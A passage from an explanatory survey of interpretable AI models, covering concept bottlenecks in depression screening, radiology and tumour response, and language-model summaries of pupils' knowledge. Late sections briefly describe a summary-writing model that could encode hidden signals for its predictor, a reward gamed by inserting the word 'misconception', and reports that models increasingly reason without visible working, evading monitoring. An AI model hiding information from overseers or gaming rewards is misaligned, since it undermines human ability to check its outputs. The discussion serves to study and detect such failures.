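IF-THEN rules then adjust these numbers. For example, a rule might add 0.5 to a song's activation if it is morning and the listener often plays that song in the morning. If this rule applies to the second song, its activation rises to 0.5 and it moves ahead of the first. The system can then give the listener the explanation, "This track is recommended, because you like to listen to it in the morning." Listeners could switch off rules they dislike.

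The rule's contribution goes directly into the ranking, so the explanation can be faithful, and this is easy to test by removing the rule. Without it, the second song drops back below the first, so the rule decided the outcome here. If the rule had applied to the first song instead, the listener would see the same explanation, even though that song would have ranked first without the rule. Innerebner and colleagues suggest disabling rules to measure their effects, and a recommender should do this before it gives a rule as the reason. Even then, the explanation describes the system's ranking and not necessarily the listener's memory.

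Innerebner and colleagues call their work a vision paper and report no experiments. They plan to extract rules from listening histories, try using language models to write and refine the rules, and test the result with users. Rules written by a language model would be readable, but someone would still need to check that each one matches the listener's behavior.

In 2023 Conjecture, an AI safety company, proposed a much more ambitious idea called "cognitive emulation". The aim was to build powerful AI systems that reason in human-like steps, so that people could follow the reasoning and know the limits of what a system can do. This proposal too was untested. The experiments on human choice suggest that making a system behave more like people can conflict with keeping its steps readable. The second stage of training made Lake and colleagues' network more like people, but it also freed the network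 from rules that a reader could have checked. Memory-ANN kept its named parts and predicted people's behaviour better than the classical models did, but only after its designers replaced a one-line formula with a network that they then had to investigate.

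## Clinical questionnaires and medical concepts as a middle layer

Clinicians make many decisions from a short list of named findings, such as the answers to a questionnaire or the signs on a scan. A developer can build a network that first estimates these findings and then makes its prediction from the estimates alone. The estimates form a readable middle layer, called a bottleneck because all information used for the prediction is meant to pass through it. An overseer can check this layer more easily than the named quantities in Memory-ANN, because a clinician can examine the same patient or scan and judge whether an estimate is right.

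### Nine symptom classifiers for depression

The PHQ-9 is a questionnaire that clinicians use to screen for depression. It asks how often a person has recently had each of nine problems: loss of interest or pleasure (anhedonia), low mood, poor sleep, fatigue, changes in eating, low self-esteem, trouble concentrating, unusually slow or restless movement, and thoughts of self-harm. Nguyen, Yates and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires*, used these symptoms to identify depressed users of Reddit, a website made up of discussion forums. Their model works in three steps:

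1. BERT, an early language model, turns the words of each post into lists of numbers.
2. Nine small classifiers read those numbers, and each gives the post a score for one symptom.
3. A second network, the depression model, reads the scores of several consecutive posts at a time and combines them into one prediction about the user.

The depression model receives only a table of 400 rows and nine columns, made from a user's first 400 posts. This makes some errors easy to trace. Nguyen and colleagues found that the classifiers often mistook remarks such as "I can't concentrate on that movie" for symptoms. A clinician could find such a post, set its concentration score to zero and recompute the prediction.

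Nobody had a large collection of posts labelled by symptom, so Nguyen and colleagues made one. They wrote patterns such as "can't sleep", searched 127 mental-health forums and another data set for matches, and treated the matching posts as positive examples. They removed posts that were cheerful, hypothetical, negated or about someone else. Their negative examples included posts that mentioned sleep without matching a pattern, and copies of positive posts with "I" changed to "she".

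They then froze BERT and the nine classifiers before training the depression model, so this training could not change what each classifier measured. The depression model learns from a different label, whether the user is depressed. If its training could also adjust the classifiers, it would push each one towards anything that separates depressed users from others, and the "sleep" score might start responding to posts about exams.

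It also keeps the classifiers' mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues tested them on 900 hand-labelled posts using F1, which combines the share of positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases found, and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The scores ranged from 0.54 for anhedonia to 0.87 for eating. Three-quarters of the anhedonia test posts showed the symptom, so a classifier that always answered "yes" would have scored 0.86, assuming that F1 refers to the positive cases as it does elsewhere in the study. Yet removing anhedonia lowered the depression model's F1 by 0.13, as much as removing fatigue and more than removing any other symptom except self-harm. A clinician should therefore read the posts behind a high anhedonia score before relying on it.

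The depression model's prediction also differs from a PHQ-9 score because the model learns how to combine posts, while the questionnaire adds up ratings for a two-week period. Nguyen and colleagues tried summing symptoms over two-week windows in a simpler version, but it performed worse because many windows contained too little evidence.

### Moving the depression model to new data

Nguyen and colleagues used three collections of Reddit users. In TRT, the depressed users were members of a depression forum and the others came from AskReddit, a general question-and-answer forum. In RSDD and eRisk, the depressed users had written that they had a diagnosis, and RSDD left out posts from mental-health forums. The table gives the AUC of models trained on TRT:

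| Model | Tested on TRT | Tested on RSDD | Tested on eRisk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine symptom scores | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Nine scores and one free neuron | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Unconstrained network | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.84 |

The unconstrained network, which takes BERT's numbers directly as input, performs better than the symptom-based one on TRT but clearly worse on RSDD. It had probably learned to tell the two forums apart by their topics and style, which works only if the depressed users and the others come from those forums. The nine symptom scores can capture much less of the difference in topics and style.

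The symptom classifiers had learned from thousands of posts that the unconstrained network never saw, so the extra data might have helped more than the constraint. The middle row of the table is evidence against this explanation. That model had the same nine classifiers plus one score per post that had no assigned meaning and that training could adjust freely, and it did worst of all on RSDD. One unnamed score was enough to let the model use the shortcut again, so an auditor who finds nine readable scores still needs to check whether anything else reaches the final step.

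The advantage was smaller with other training data. When Nguyen and colleagues trained on RSDD, the unconstrained network scored higher on eRisk (0.84 to 0.80), and the two models tied on TRT. When they trained on eRisk, the symptom model scored higher on TRT (0.90 to 0.83), and the two tied on RSDD. The bottleneck seems to help most when the training data contain a strong shortcut that cannot be represented by the named symptoms. Tests on held-out users from the same collection would not show this benefit, because the shortcut works for those users too.

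None of these labels is a clinical diagnosis. A depressed person who never mentions it online counts as healthy, and a worried relative who posts in a depression forum may count as depressed. Questionnaire answers would be better evidence, but still not conclusive. *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* (2025) warns that the PHQ-9 was designed for screening in primary care and has low specificity in specialist mental-health settings, where it flags many patients who do not have depression. Nguyen and colleagues present their models as aids for professionals and do not guarantee accuracy on other data, even from social media.

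### Language models that complete the questionnaire

Later systems use a large language model to judge the symptoms. The review *AI Models for Depressive Disorder Detection and Diagnosis* (2025) describes growing agreement among researchers that text-based systems should follow the symptoms of the PHQ-9. In *Interpretable Depression Detection from Social Media Text Using LLM-Derived Embeddings*, Kim, Imieye and Yin (2025) found that language models without task-specific training were good at separating depressed users from others but struggled to grade the severity of depression.

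*HiMA-MDD* (Chen and Peng, 2026) uses recorded clinical interviews instead of social media. Several language-model agents collect relevant answers, score each item of the PHQ-8 (the PHQ-9 without the question on self-harm) from 0 to 3, and check one another's scores. An ordinary program then adds up the eight scores and reports a positive screen if the total is 10 or more. If a clinician lowers the fatigue score from 3 to 1, a total of 11 becomes 9 and the screen becomes negative. The clinician can predict this effect without a computer, which is not possible with Nguyen and colleagues' learned depression model.

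The system reached a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each category) of 0.78. The same language model scored 0.65 when it rated all eight items from a single prompt. Chen and Peng also cite another study in which general models such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.68 to 0.73. The accuracy figures imply a test set of 56 interviews, so the system classified about three more people correctly than the most accurate rival that Chen and Peng ran themselves.

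An optional calibration step raised macro F1 to 0.81 but made the explanation less faithful. It replaces each item score with the output of a regression that also uses the agents' confidence, information about the recording and the history of revisions. The clinician still sees the quotations given for the original scores. If the agents gave sleep a 2 and calibration changed it to 1, the quotations would explain the 2, but the total would include the 1.

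A person's posts may not mention every symptom that a questionnaire asks about. Most earlier systems scored the unmentioned symptoms anyway, as if they were absent. *From Relevant Posts to Attributable Spans* (Manduru and Domeniconi, 2026) instead has a language model copy the exact words in which Reddit users describe their own symptoms, for each of the 21 items of the Beck Depression Inventory. A program then discards any quotation that does not occur in the post, and leaves an item unscored if no quotation remains.

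Finding such evidence is still difficult. Of the posts the model selected, annotators had marked only 17 per cent as showing symptoms, compared with 9 or 10 per cent for earlier methods. The model once took "they get really violent" as evidence of the user's own agitation, but the user worked at a clinic and was describing children there. Manduru and Domeniconi added a second check to catch such errors before scoring. A clinician can also catch them, because the quotation is short and comes with its source.

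*Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) found directions in a language model's internal numbers that correspond to groups of symptoms. Texts' positions along these directions followed the order in which clinicians had ranked them for mood, bodily symptoms and suicidality. These positions are a side read-out, like RegKT's proficiency score. They may describe a text well, but that doesn't show that a diagnosis made by the same model depends on them.

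*SIGMA* (2026) uses ideas from item response theory, giving each PHQ-8 item learned thresholds and a discrimination value, which measures how sharply the item separates levels of severity. Items about mood and thinking had higher discrimination than items about the body and behaviour. According to the study, these values describe how the model uses the items, not the properties of the questionnaire, so the difference should not be read as a finding about patients.

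Accurate predictions from symptom scores are weak evidence that each score measures its own symptom, because symptoms tend to rise and fall together. In *Depressive symptoms are reflected differently across digital contexts* (2026), one general depression factor accounted for 81 to 87 per cent of the reliable variance in the PHQ-9. A network could therefore predict depression quite well from nine scores that all measured general distress. To check whether the "sleep" score measures sleep, a developer has to compare it with people's answers about sleep, preferably among people who are equally depressed overall.

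### Three ways to train a concept bottleneck

The knee x-ray model from Koh and colleagues has the same two-part design, which they write as

prediction = f(g(x))

where g estimates the concepts and f makes the prediction from them. They compared three ways to train the two parts:

- **Independent:** g learns to predict radiologists' concept ratings from the images. Separately, f learns to predict the arthritis grade from the radiologists' own ratings.
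- **Sequential:** g learns first, in the same way. Then f learns to predict the grade from g's estimates, errors included. Nguyen and colleagues' depression model follows this order.
- **Joint:** g and f learn together, and training reduces the error in the grade plus λ times the error in the concepts. The number λ sets how much the concepts matter.

The choice of training method affects what happens when a person makes an intervention, which means replacing a concept score with the value they believe is correct and recomputing the prediction. Suppose, as an invented example, that the only concept is the narrowing of the joint, that the correct grade always equals its true value, and that g's estimate is always 70 per cent of that value. For a knee whose true value is 2, g gives 1.4. An independently trained f then predicts 1.4, while a sequentially trained f has learned to scale g's estimates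 up and correctly predicts 2. If a radiologist corrects the estimate to 2, the independent model predicts 2, but the sequential model scales the correction up too and predicts about 2.9.

Koh and colleagues found a milder version of this trade-off in 36,369 knee x-rays. Their models used ten concepts to predict a grade from 0 to 3. The typical error was 0.435 grade points for the independent model and 0.418 for the other two. When the radiologists' ratings replaced the models' values for all ten concepts, the independent model did best.

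An ordinary network without concepts had an error of 0.441, so the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy here. The sequential model matched that network when trained on about a quarter of the data. But knee arthritis is a favourable case, because radiologists use these same concepts to decide the grade. Koh and colleagues tested bird species identification with 112 visible features as the concepts. The best bottleneck model was wrong 19.9 per cent of the time, compared with 17.5 per cent for the ordinary network.

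Correcting only two concepts reduced the knee error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. A program made these corrections instead of a radiologist, filling in the recorded ratings in an order that Koh and colleagues had worked out on other x-rays. The test therefore did not account for human mistakes or time limits. A model's accuracy alone also does not show how well corrections will work. When λ was only 0.01, the joint model's concepts no longer matched their names as closely, and replacing them with the true values made the predicted grade slightly less accurate. This is one sign of leakage, which *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) investigated with ten knee concepts of the same kind. Corrections also helped less when f was a weighted sum, which is easier to read, than when it was a small network, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

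They also trained an ordinary network without the bottleneck and estimated the concepts from its internal numbers afterwards. These estimates had an average error of 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck models. If developers already know which concepts clinicians use, it is better to train the network on them from the start.

### Clinical rules inside TRACE

Medical findings often depend on one another, but Koh and colleagues treated the concepts as separate. *TRACE* (Tarek, Saber and colleagues, 2026) built such dependencies into a model for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. Doctors judge how a patient is responding to treatment by comparing two MRI scans using the RANO criteria. These use the tumour's volume and its "SPD", here the product of its two largest perpendicular diameters on one slice of the scan.

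| Response | Change in volume | Change in SPD |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | no measurable tumour left | no measurable tumour left |
| Partial | down by at least 65% | down by at least 50% |
| Stable | between the other limits | between the other limits |
| Progressive | up by at least 40% | up by at least 25% |

Either measure can decide the category, and a new tumour site also counts as progression. TRACE follows the same reasoning in five steps:

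1. An image network turns the two scans, together with tumour outlines drawn by another program, into a list of numbers.
2. Small networks estimate the root concepts from that list: the tumour's volume and SPD at each date.
3. Fixed formulas compute the derived concepts, which are the percentage changes and a yes-or-no flag for each threshold.
4. The system adds two facts that it does not estimate from the image, namely the time between the scans and whether a new tumour site has appeared.
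5. A learned classifier combines everything into one of the four responses.

Suppose TRACE estimates that a tumour has grown from 10 to 12 cubic centimetres, a rise of 20 per cent, so the progression flag for volume stays off. A clinician then measures the second scan and enters 15 instead. The formulas recalculate the rise as 50 per cent and turn the flag on. In a model that treats all concepts as separate, the clinician would have to correct the percentage and the flag by hand, or the classifier would receive contradictory values.

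The correction affects other values only through the formulas, so the SPD estimate does not change, although a tumour with a larger volume is probably wider too. The last step is also learned, so turning the flag on does not guarantee that the classifier will predict "progressive". In one published case, however, correcting two volumes changed TRACE's prediction from complete response to progression for a patient whose disease had progressed.

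Entering a correct value can even make the result worse. Suppose a tumour has stayed at 10 cubic centimetres but TRACE estimates 15 on both scans. The errors cancel out, so the calculated change is correctly 0. If a clinician corrects only the first estimate, the tumour appears to have grown from 10 to 15, and the progression flag comes on. This may partly explain why macro F1 fell from about 0.48 to about 0.39 when Tarek and colleagues corrected randomly chosen concepts. Clinicians using such a system should check both scans before correcting either estimate.

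The evidence that well-chosen corrections help is inconsistent. In the main results, Tarek and colleagues corrected the most useful concepts first and report an average macro F1 of 0.576 over one to eight corrections. In an appendix table, however, the score stays at 0.481 from zero to six corrections. They do not explain the discrepancy. They also ranked the concepts by usefulness using the same test cases, so a clinician would not have this ranking in practice.

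### TRACE's accuracy and its no-leakage guarantee

Without corrections, TRACE reached a macro F1 of 0.477 over the four responses. Three published models without a bottleneck scored 0.500, 0.505 and 0.616 on the same data set. Tarek and colleagues did not test TRACE's own image network without the bottleneck, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the concepts. The data set was also small, with 361 pairs of scans from at most 91 patients, and TRACE's score varied from 0.359 to 0.696 between the five test groups. TRACE scored higher on the simpler question of whether the disease had progressed, with a macro F1 of 0.709.

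RANO already has thresholds for the last step, but they scored lower than the learned classifier. Tarek and colleagues applied the thresholds to the concept values computed from the tumour outlines, which gave a score of only 0.346 and missed 41 per cent of the progression cases. The experts who labelled the scans probably also considered things that the measurements leave out, such as steroid treatment and the patient's condition. With TRACE's own estimates, the thresholds scored 0.238, half the learned classifier's score.

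The classifier may have done better because it weighs the measurements more sensibly, but it may also have had more information. Tarek and colleagues offer a proof that, once the values in the bottleneck are fixed, the classifier has no further access to the image. However, TRACE passes the classifier embeddings as well as the readable measurements. An embedding is a longer list of unnamed numbers that each small network in step 2 produces first, then uses to derive the volume or SPD. Tarek and colleagues acknowledge that the embeddings may carry "residual information beyond the scalar concept value".

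The guarantee therefore covers only image information that bypasses the bottleneck, not information that passes through it. Two patients with the same measurements could receive different predictions, and the displayed concepts would not explain the difference. If an embedding stays the same when a clinician corrects the volume, it still carries the image information from before the correction. Tarek and colleagues could test how much this matters by passing only the readable numbers to the classifier.

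They might not need the embeddings. TRACE learns to estimate volumes that were calculated from the tumour outlines, which it also receives as input. A short program could measure the volumes directly, just as one already detects new tumour sites, and a clinician could correct the outline itself. This would also avoid some poor estimates. TRACE's progression flag for volume was right 99 per cent of the time, but its flag for SPD was right only 40 per cent of the time.

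### A lung-nodule model and what its guarantee covers

*Certified, Not Explained* (Parveen and Zia, 2026) describes a bottleneck model that judges whether a lung nodule, a small lump on a CT scan, looks malignant. The network scores six features that radiologists had rated: spiculation (spiky edges), margin, roundness, lobulation, texture and subtlety (how hard the nodule is to see). The last step receives only these six readable scores. It is a logistic regression, which puts a weighted sum of the scores through the σ curve to give a probability of malignancy.

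The effect of an intervention is easy to work out. Suppose the weight on spiculation is 2 and the predicted probability of malignancy is 0.40. If a radiologist raises the spiculation score from 0.3 to 0.8, the sum grows by 1 and the probability rises to 0.64, whatever the image looks like.

Parveen and Zia also limit which parts of the image can affect the concept scores. Their network divides the image into 64 patches and masks about two-thirds of them. They proved that, as long as the mask stays fixed, nothing in a masked patch can affect the six scores or the final probability. They then tested this on 15 trained models by filling the masked patches with random noise, and the outputs did not change at all. When they disabled a necessary part of the masking, the outputs changed a great deal.

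The guarantee does not cover the choice of mask, because the network opens or closes each patch according to that patch's own content. In an earlier version of the model, Parveen and Zia replaced the closed patches with air and recomputed the mask. Every closed patch opened, and the concept scores changed. A radiologist can therefore be sure that the details inside a closed patch did not affect the scores, but the patch might have opened if it had looked different.

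The guarantee doesn't make the open patches a medical explanation either. Parveen and Zia retrained the model with shuffled concept and malignancy labels, so it could learn nothing true about either, but kept the nodule outlines that help to train the mask. The individual concept maps resembled the originals as closely as maps from an ordinary retraining did. So a map labelled "spiculation" shows roughly where the nodule is, but is not evidence that the model found spiky edges there. The guarantee also doesn't rule out leakage in the concept scores.

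The model's AUC was 0.843, compared with 0.869 for a similar network without the bottleneck or the mask and 0.908 for a conventional image network without a bottleneck. Its concept scores correlated at only 0.40 with the radiologists' average ratings. Replacing five of the six scores with those ratings raised the AUC to about 0.893, but replacing the sixth lowered it slightly. In one of the five test groups, the model's own scores predicted malignancy better than the radiologists' ratings. Parveen and Zia suggest that leakage or unusual ratings in that group could explain this, but could not tell which.

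"Malignant" in this data set means that the radiologists' average suspicion was above 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, not that a biopsy found cancer. A higher AUC after an intervention therefore shows closer agreement with the radiologists' overall opinions of the nodules, and some of those opinions may be wrong.

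## Language models that must predict from a written summary

A language model can describe a mistake that is not on any list of skills or symptoms, such as adding two fractions by adding their numerators and adding their denominators. But a model that writes well about a pupil may still track the pupil's knowledge poorly.

### A language model as the record of a pupil

Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Problems with Large Language Models for Learner Modelling*, compared Llama 3 8B, a small open language model from 2024, with DKT on 450,146 answers from 7,981 ASSISTments students. Llama's prompt listed a student's earlier answers, each with a question number, the name of the skill and whether the answer was right. The model had to reply 1 or 0 for the next answer, and the researchers converted its internal scores for those two replies into a probability. They tested the model as released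 and again after fine-tuning (further training) on other students' histories.

| Model | AUC | Updates in the wrong direction | Average change between attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DKT | 0.83 | 41% | 0.11 |
| Llama 3 8B as released | 0.69 | 50% | 0.12 |
| Llama 3 8B after fine-tuning | 0.77 | 45% | 0.29 |

The released model moved its estimates the wrong way half the time, about the same as chance. It also predicted correct answers almost every time and, judging by the published scores, predicted only 20 per cent of the wrong ones. Fine-tuning helped but made the estimates less stable. When one student answered three questions in a row correctly on multiplying and dividing integers, the fine-tuned model's estimate dropped to 50 per cent after the second answer, then rose to 85 per cent after the third. Fine-tuning took 198 hours on two high-end processors, while DKT trained in under a minute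 on a much cheaper one.

Hooshyar and colleagues conclude that language models alone are unsuitable as the core of a tutoring system's record of its learners, but one experiment with one small model can't support so broad a conclusion. The prompt also gave question numbers without the questions, so the model could not use its main strength, reading. DKT is not a good record either. Hooshyar and colleagues call its updates "directionally correct", although 41 per cent were not, and a teacher can't read its hidden state.

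A language model that predicts from a list of a pupil's past answers keeps no separate estimate of the pupil. It rereads the list for each prediction, so a teacher has no estimate to check or correct. The experiment exposes this problem, which a bigger model would not automatically solve.

### A writer and a predictor

Berthon and van der Schaar (2025), in *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling*, put a written summary in between. Their design uses two language models, a writer f and a predictor g:

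S = f(X)

P(correct) = g(q, S)

The writer reads a pupil's past answers X, with the text of the questions, and writes a short summary S. The predictor receives S and a new question q, and predicts whether the pupil will answer it correctly. It has no access to X, so all its information about this pupil comes from the summary. This is a concept bottleneck with free text in place of a fixed list of scores.

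An ordinary language model can fill either role without extra training, but Berthon and van der Schaar also trained the writer:

1. For one pupil, the writer produces five different summaries.
2. The predictor, whose weights stay frozen, uses each summary to predict the pupil's answers to 20 questions that the writer has not seen.
3. Each summary earns a reward equal to the share of correct predictions.
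4. Training makes the writer more likely to produce the summaries that beat the average of the five, and less likely to produce the others.

Suppose the five summaries lead to 12, 14, 15, 15 and 19 correct predictions. The average is 15, so training makes the writer more likely to produce the summary that scored 19 and less likely to produce those that scored 12 and 14. This method doesn't require anyone to write example summaries for the writer to copy.

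### One pupil, four scores and a paragraph

Berthon and van der Schaar simulated 2,000 pupils doing arithmetic, because checking a summary requires knowing what the pupil really knows. One simulated pupil had mastered addition, subtraction and multiplication but not division. This pupil also had three misconceptions: failing any question containing a 6, forgetting to carry when adding, and failing questions with negative numbers.

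NeuralCD, trained on the same data, gave the pupil 0.59 for addition, 0.53 for subtraction, 0.76 for multiplication and 0.23 for division. A teacher would rightly set more division, but might also set general practice in subtraction, which this pupil can do. If the two numbers in a subtraction question are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 15, 47 per cent of the questions have a negative answer, so a pupil who fails only on those looks mediocre at subtraction as a whole.

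According to the trained writer's summary, the pupil excelled at addition and multiplication, was weak at subtraction, "especially with negative results", consistently failed at division, and seemed to have trouble multiplying by 6 or 7. This is more useful than the four scores because it shows the teacher what the pupil needs to practise. But the pupil had no problem with 7, and the trouble with 6 was not limited to multiplication. The summary also left out that the pupil forgot to carry. A teacher can't tell from the wording which claims are right, but can find out by asking the pupil a few questions, such as 7 × 3 and 8 + 5.

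### What the summary costs in accuracy

Berthon and van der Schaar measured how much worse language models predict from a written summary by letting the same models predict directly from the full history. They used the simulated pupils and real pupils from Eedi, an online mathematics platform.

| Model and measure | Simulated, full history | Simulated, summary only | Eedi, full history | Eedi, summary only |
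|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, accuracy | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o, accuracy | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 3 27B, accuracy | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 3 27B, AUC | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.67 |

The summary seems to reduce accuracy only a little, and Gemma, an open model from Google, was even more accurate with it on the simulated pupils. From the full history, Gemma was very good at ranking the questions a pupil would get right above the others, but it put the dividing line between "yes" and "no" in the wrong place. The summary moved that line to a better place, though the AUC figures in the last row show that it also lost some of the information behind the ranking. OpenAI does not give outsiders the internal scores needed to calculate AUC for its GPT models, so the summary could be losing information there too.

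Pupils answered 68 per cent of the Eedi questions correctly, so a program that always predicted a correct answer would have an accuracy of about 0.68, the same as GPT-5 with its summaries.

Fine-tuning the predictor helped. With GPT-5 as the writer and a fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B as the predictor, the AUC on Eedi was 0.73, compared with 0.67 for NeuralCD and 0.57 for DKT. On XES3G5M, a Chinese mathematics data set, the same pair reached 0.76, below NeuralCD's 0.80. Language models did better than DKT on Eedi but worse in Hooshyar and colleagues' experiment. This is probably largely because Berthon and van der Schaar gave their models the text of the questions and had only 623 answer histories from Eedi, very few for training DKT.

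The two-model design takes up to ten times as long as the older methods. Like IRT, it assumes that a pupil's knowledge stays fixed, so Berthon and van der Schaar used only answers from single sittings. It is still unclear whether a writer could keep a summary up to date over a term, a task that Llama did badly.

### Better predictions without better diagnosis

GPT-4o predicted 98 per cent of answers correctly when it received the true description of each simulated pupil, and 80 per cent when it used summaries it had written itself from 50 answers. So the predictor can use a good summary, and the hard part is writing one. Pairing GPT-4o with the much weaker Qwen2.5 7B also suggests that writing is the harder part. Accuracy was 77 per cent when GPT-4o wrote the summaries and Qwen predicted the answers, but 67 per cent when they swapped roles. The 98 per cent figure is a ceiling for an artificial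 case, because the true descriptions are the rules that generated the answers, and nobody has such a description of a real child.

Training the writer raised accuracy from 0.92 to 0.99 for simulated pupils without misconceptions and from 0.74 to 0.82 for those with three or more. Berthon and van der Schaar had GPT-5 compare the summaries with the truth. As training went on, the summaries became more specific and more accurate about which operations a pupil had mastered. But they did not become significantly better at identifying misconceptions, and they contained about as many invented ones as before.

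The reward may explain this. Each of the four operations supplies about 5 of the 20 questions, so a summary that is wrong about whether a pupil has mastered division can lead to five wrong predictions. The misconception "fails multiplications involving 7" affects 19 per cent of multiplication questions when both numbers run from 1 to 10, or about one of the 20 questions, so the writer gains very little reward for finding it. Yet it may be the most useful line in the summary to a teacher, who can correct the misconception in an afternoon.

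Rewarding a model directly for reporting misconceptions requires some way of checking that the pupil actually has them. Another experiment rewarded the writer whenever its summary contained the word "misconception", and the share of summaries containing it rose from under 80 per cent to over 95 per cent. Even "The pupil has no misconceptions" would have earned the reward. The training may have made the summaries look more insightful to a teacher, but no measurement showed that they contained more insight.

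GPT-5, rather than teachers, judged the summaries, and it was also one of the models being compared. It did not know which model had written each summary, but it rated its own summaries highest overall, and a model may well favour its own style.

### Is the summary faithful?

The summary is more faithful than most written explanations in one respect. It is the predictor's only information about the pupil, so it can't be a separate account written alongside the real calculation. Correcting the summary can also change the predictions. Berthon and van der Schaar removed every question on one operation from the pupils' histories, then added one true sentence to each summary about whether the pupil had mastered that operation. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 0.75 to 0.79. A program supplied these sentences, but a teacher could add one after watching a pupil in class.

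Even with this kind of faithfulness, a predictor may not take the same information from a summary as a teacher does. GPT-5's summary of another simulated pupil called the pupil "strong in basic addition" and listed four sums the pupil had missed: 3+8, 8+12, 6+15 and 15+8. All four require carrying, and forgetting to carry was one of this pupil's misconceptions, but the summary never mentions it. Most readers, such as a busy teacher, would see "strong" and miss the pattern, while a predictor could pick it up from the list and expect the pupil to fail 9+7. Summaries that contain raw answers also bring back part of the history they were supposed to replace.

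The writer could also convey information in less visible ways. Because it is rewarded for anything that helps the predictor, it might drift into using "solid" for pupils likely to fail the next question and "strong" for those likely to pass. A frozen predictor presumably interprets these words much as it would in other English text, which makes a private code unlikely, though the writer could still exploit quirks in how it interprets them. The risk seems greater when the predictor is trained on one writer's summaries, because it can then learn that writer's habits, such as using longer sentences about weaker pupils.

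Berthon and van der Schaar report no test for such signals. When they swapped in four other predictors, GPT-4o's summaries still worked, with accuracies between 0.72 and 0.82. This offers some reassurance about an untrained writer, because it suggests the useful content was in ordinary language. A developer could repeat the swap with a trained writer, or have another program reword every summary before the predictor reads it. If accuracy fell sharply after a rewording that kept the meaning, the predictor must have been using something other than the meaning.

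The alternative to a written summary is the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers, but models depend on this reasoning less and less. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, reports that in British government tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without any written working, problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could do this for problems that would take about 6 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the tests, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening.

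### Concept layers inside a language model

Developers can also build named concepts into the language model itself, and *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) describes several ways to do this. Text Bottleneck Models classify a text using human-readable concepts, often proposed by another language model. The paper's own design learns its concept dimensions at several layers, so someone has to work out afterwards what those dimensions mean.

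A strict bottleneck is a problem for a model that writes text, because choosing the next word requires grammar, spelling and other knowledge that no list of concepts covers. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes one remedy, which adds an unnamed channel alongside the concepts and uses training to discourage that channel from carrying information about them.

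The largest measured example is Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs, which Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe. A language model gives every possible next word a score, and words with higher scores are more likely to appear. In Steerling-8B that score is a sum:

score of a word = contributions of all the concepts + residual

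The residual is the part of a word's score that no concept explains. In an invented example, the word "goal" gets 3.0 from "sports", 0.8 from "business planning" and 1.2 from the residual, for a total of 5.0. If a user switches "sports" off, the score falls to 2.0, and the user can work this out beforehand.

No existing list of concepts was large enough, so Guide Labs made one. A program collected free-form tags from millions of documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, from broad topics to styles such as sarcasm. A second program used these concepts to label over a trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) of training text.

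The concept layer takes up about 4 per cent of the model's parameters. To measure its effect on performance, Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without it across a roughly thousandfold range of computation. The layer caused a small loss in performance that stayed constant with scale. The larger models also sent more of each prediction through the concepts and less through the residual. Steerling-8B came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. That comparison mixes the effect of the concept layer with the effect of less training, so the paired models are better evidence that the layer does little harm to performance.

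The sum of the contributions is exact, but their labels may be inaccurate. Madsen and colleagues therefore separate causal faithfulness, where a contribution correctly predicts the effect of an edit, from semantic faithfulness, where the label correctly describes what the concept contains. In their example, a "sports" concept also carries hidden information about gender. Switching it off changes the score by exactly the predicted amount, but someone relying on the label wouldn't know that they had also switched off information about gender. This kind of hidden information is called leakage, and Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that ordinary concept bottlenecks don't prevent it either.

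The layer also explains only the last step. It shows that "sports" raised the score of "goal", but it is still as hard as in any other language model to follow how the rest of the network determined the text was about sport. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim the whole model is understandable.

Concepts of this kind are also of limited use to a teacher because they describe text. If a tutoring program ran on such a model and the concept "fractions" were active, the teacher would learn that the conversation was about fractions, which was probably obvious, but not whether the pupil could add them. For the model to show that, a developer would have to add concepts about pupils, such as "forgets to carry", and find enough correctly labelled examples to train them.

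## Hidden information in concept scores and what happens when a person corrects them

Suppose a model gives two lung nodules scores of 0.61 and 0.69 for "spiculated margin". The radiologist's screen shows any score above 0.5 as "present", so the nodules look alike, but the model's last step classifies a nodule as malignant only if the score is above 0.65. The first nodule is benign and the second is malignant, so both predictions are right. The radiologist then looks at the first scan, correctly agrees that the margin is spiculated, and confirms it by changing 0.61 to 1. This changes the model's prediction for that nodule from benign to malignant, which is wrong.

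A score above 0.5 meant that the margin was spiculated, but the exact value also reflected something else, perhaps the nodule's size. This extra information is called leakage. Joint training encourages it, because slightly raising the scores of large spiculated nodules improves the malignancy predictions without causing any sign to be misclassified. Leakage can also arise by accident. If spikes are easier to detect on large nodules, those nodules get higher scores, and the last step can learn to use the difference.

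Researchers noticed the problem soon after Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) found that scores with decimals carry extra information, which can make the last step harder to interpret. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu and colleagues, 2021) examined which parts of an image affected each score and found nothing there that corresponded to the concept. A score can therefore be accurate without depending on the feature it is named after.

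### Measuring leakage

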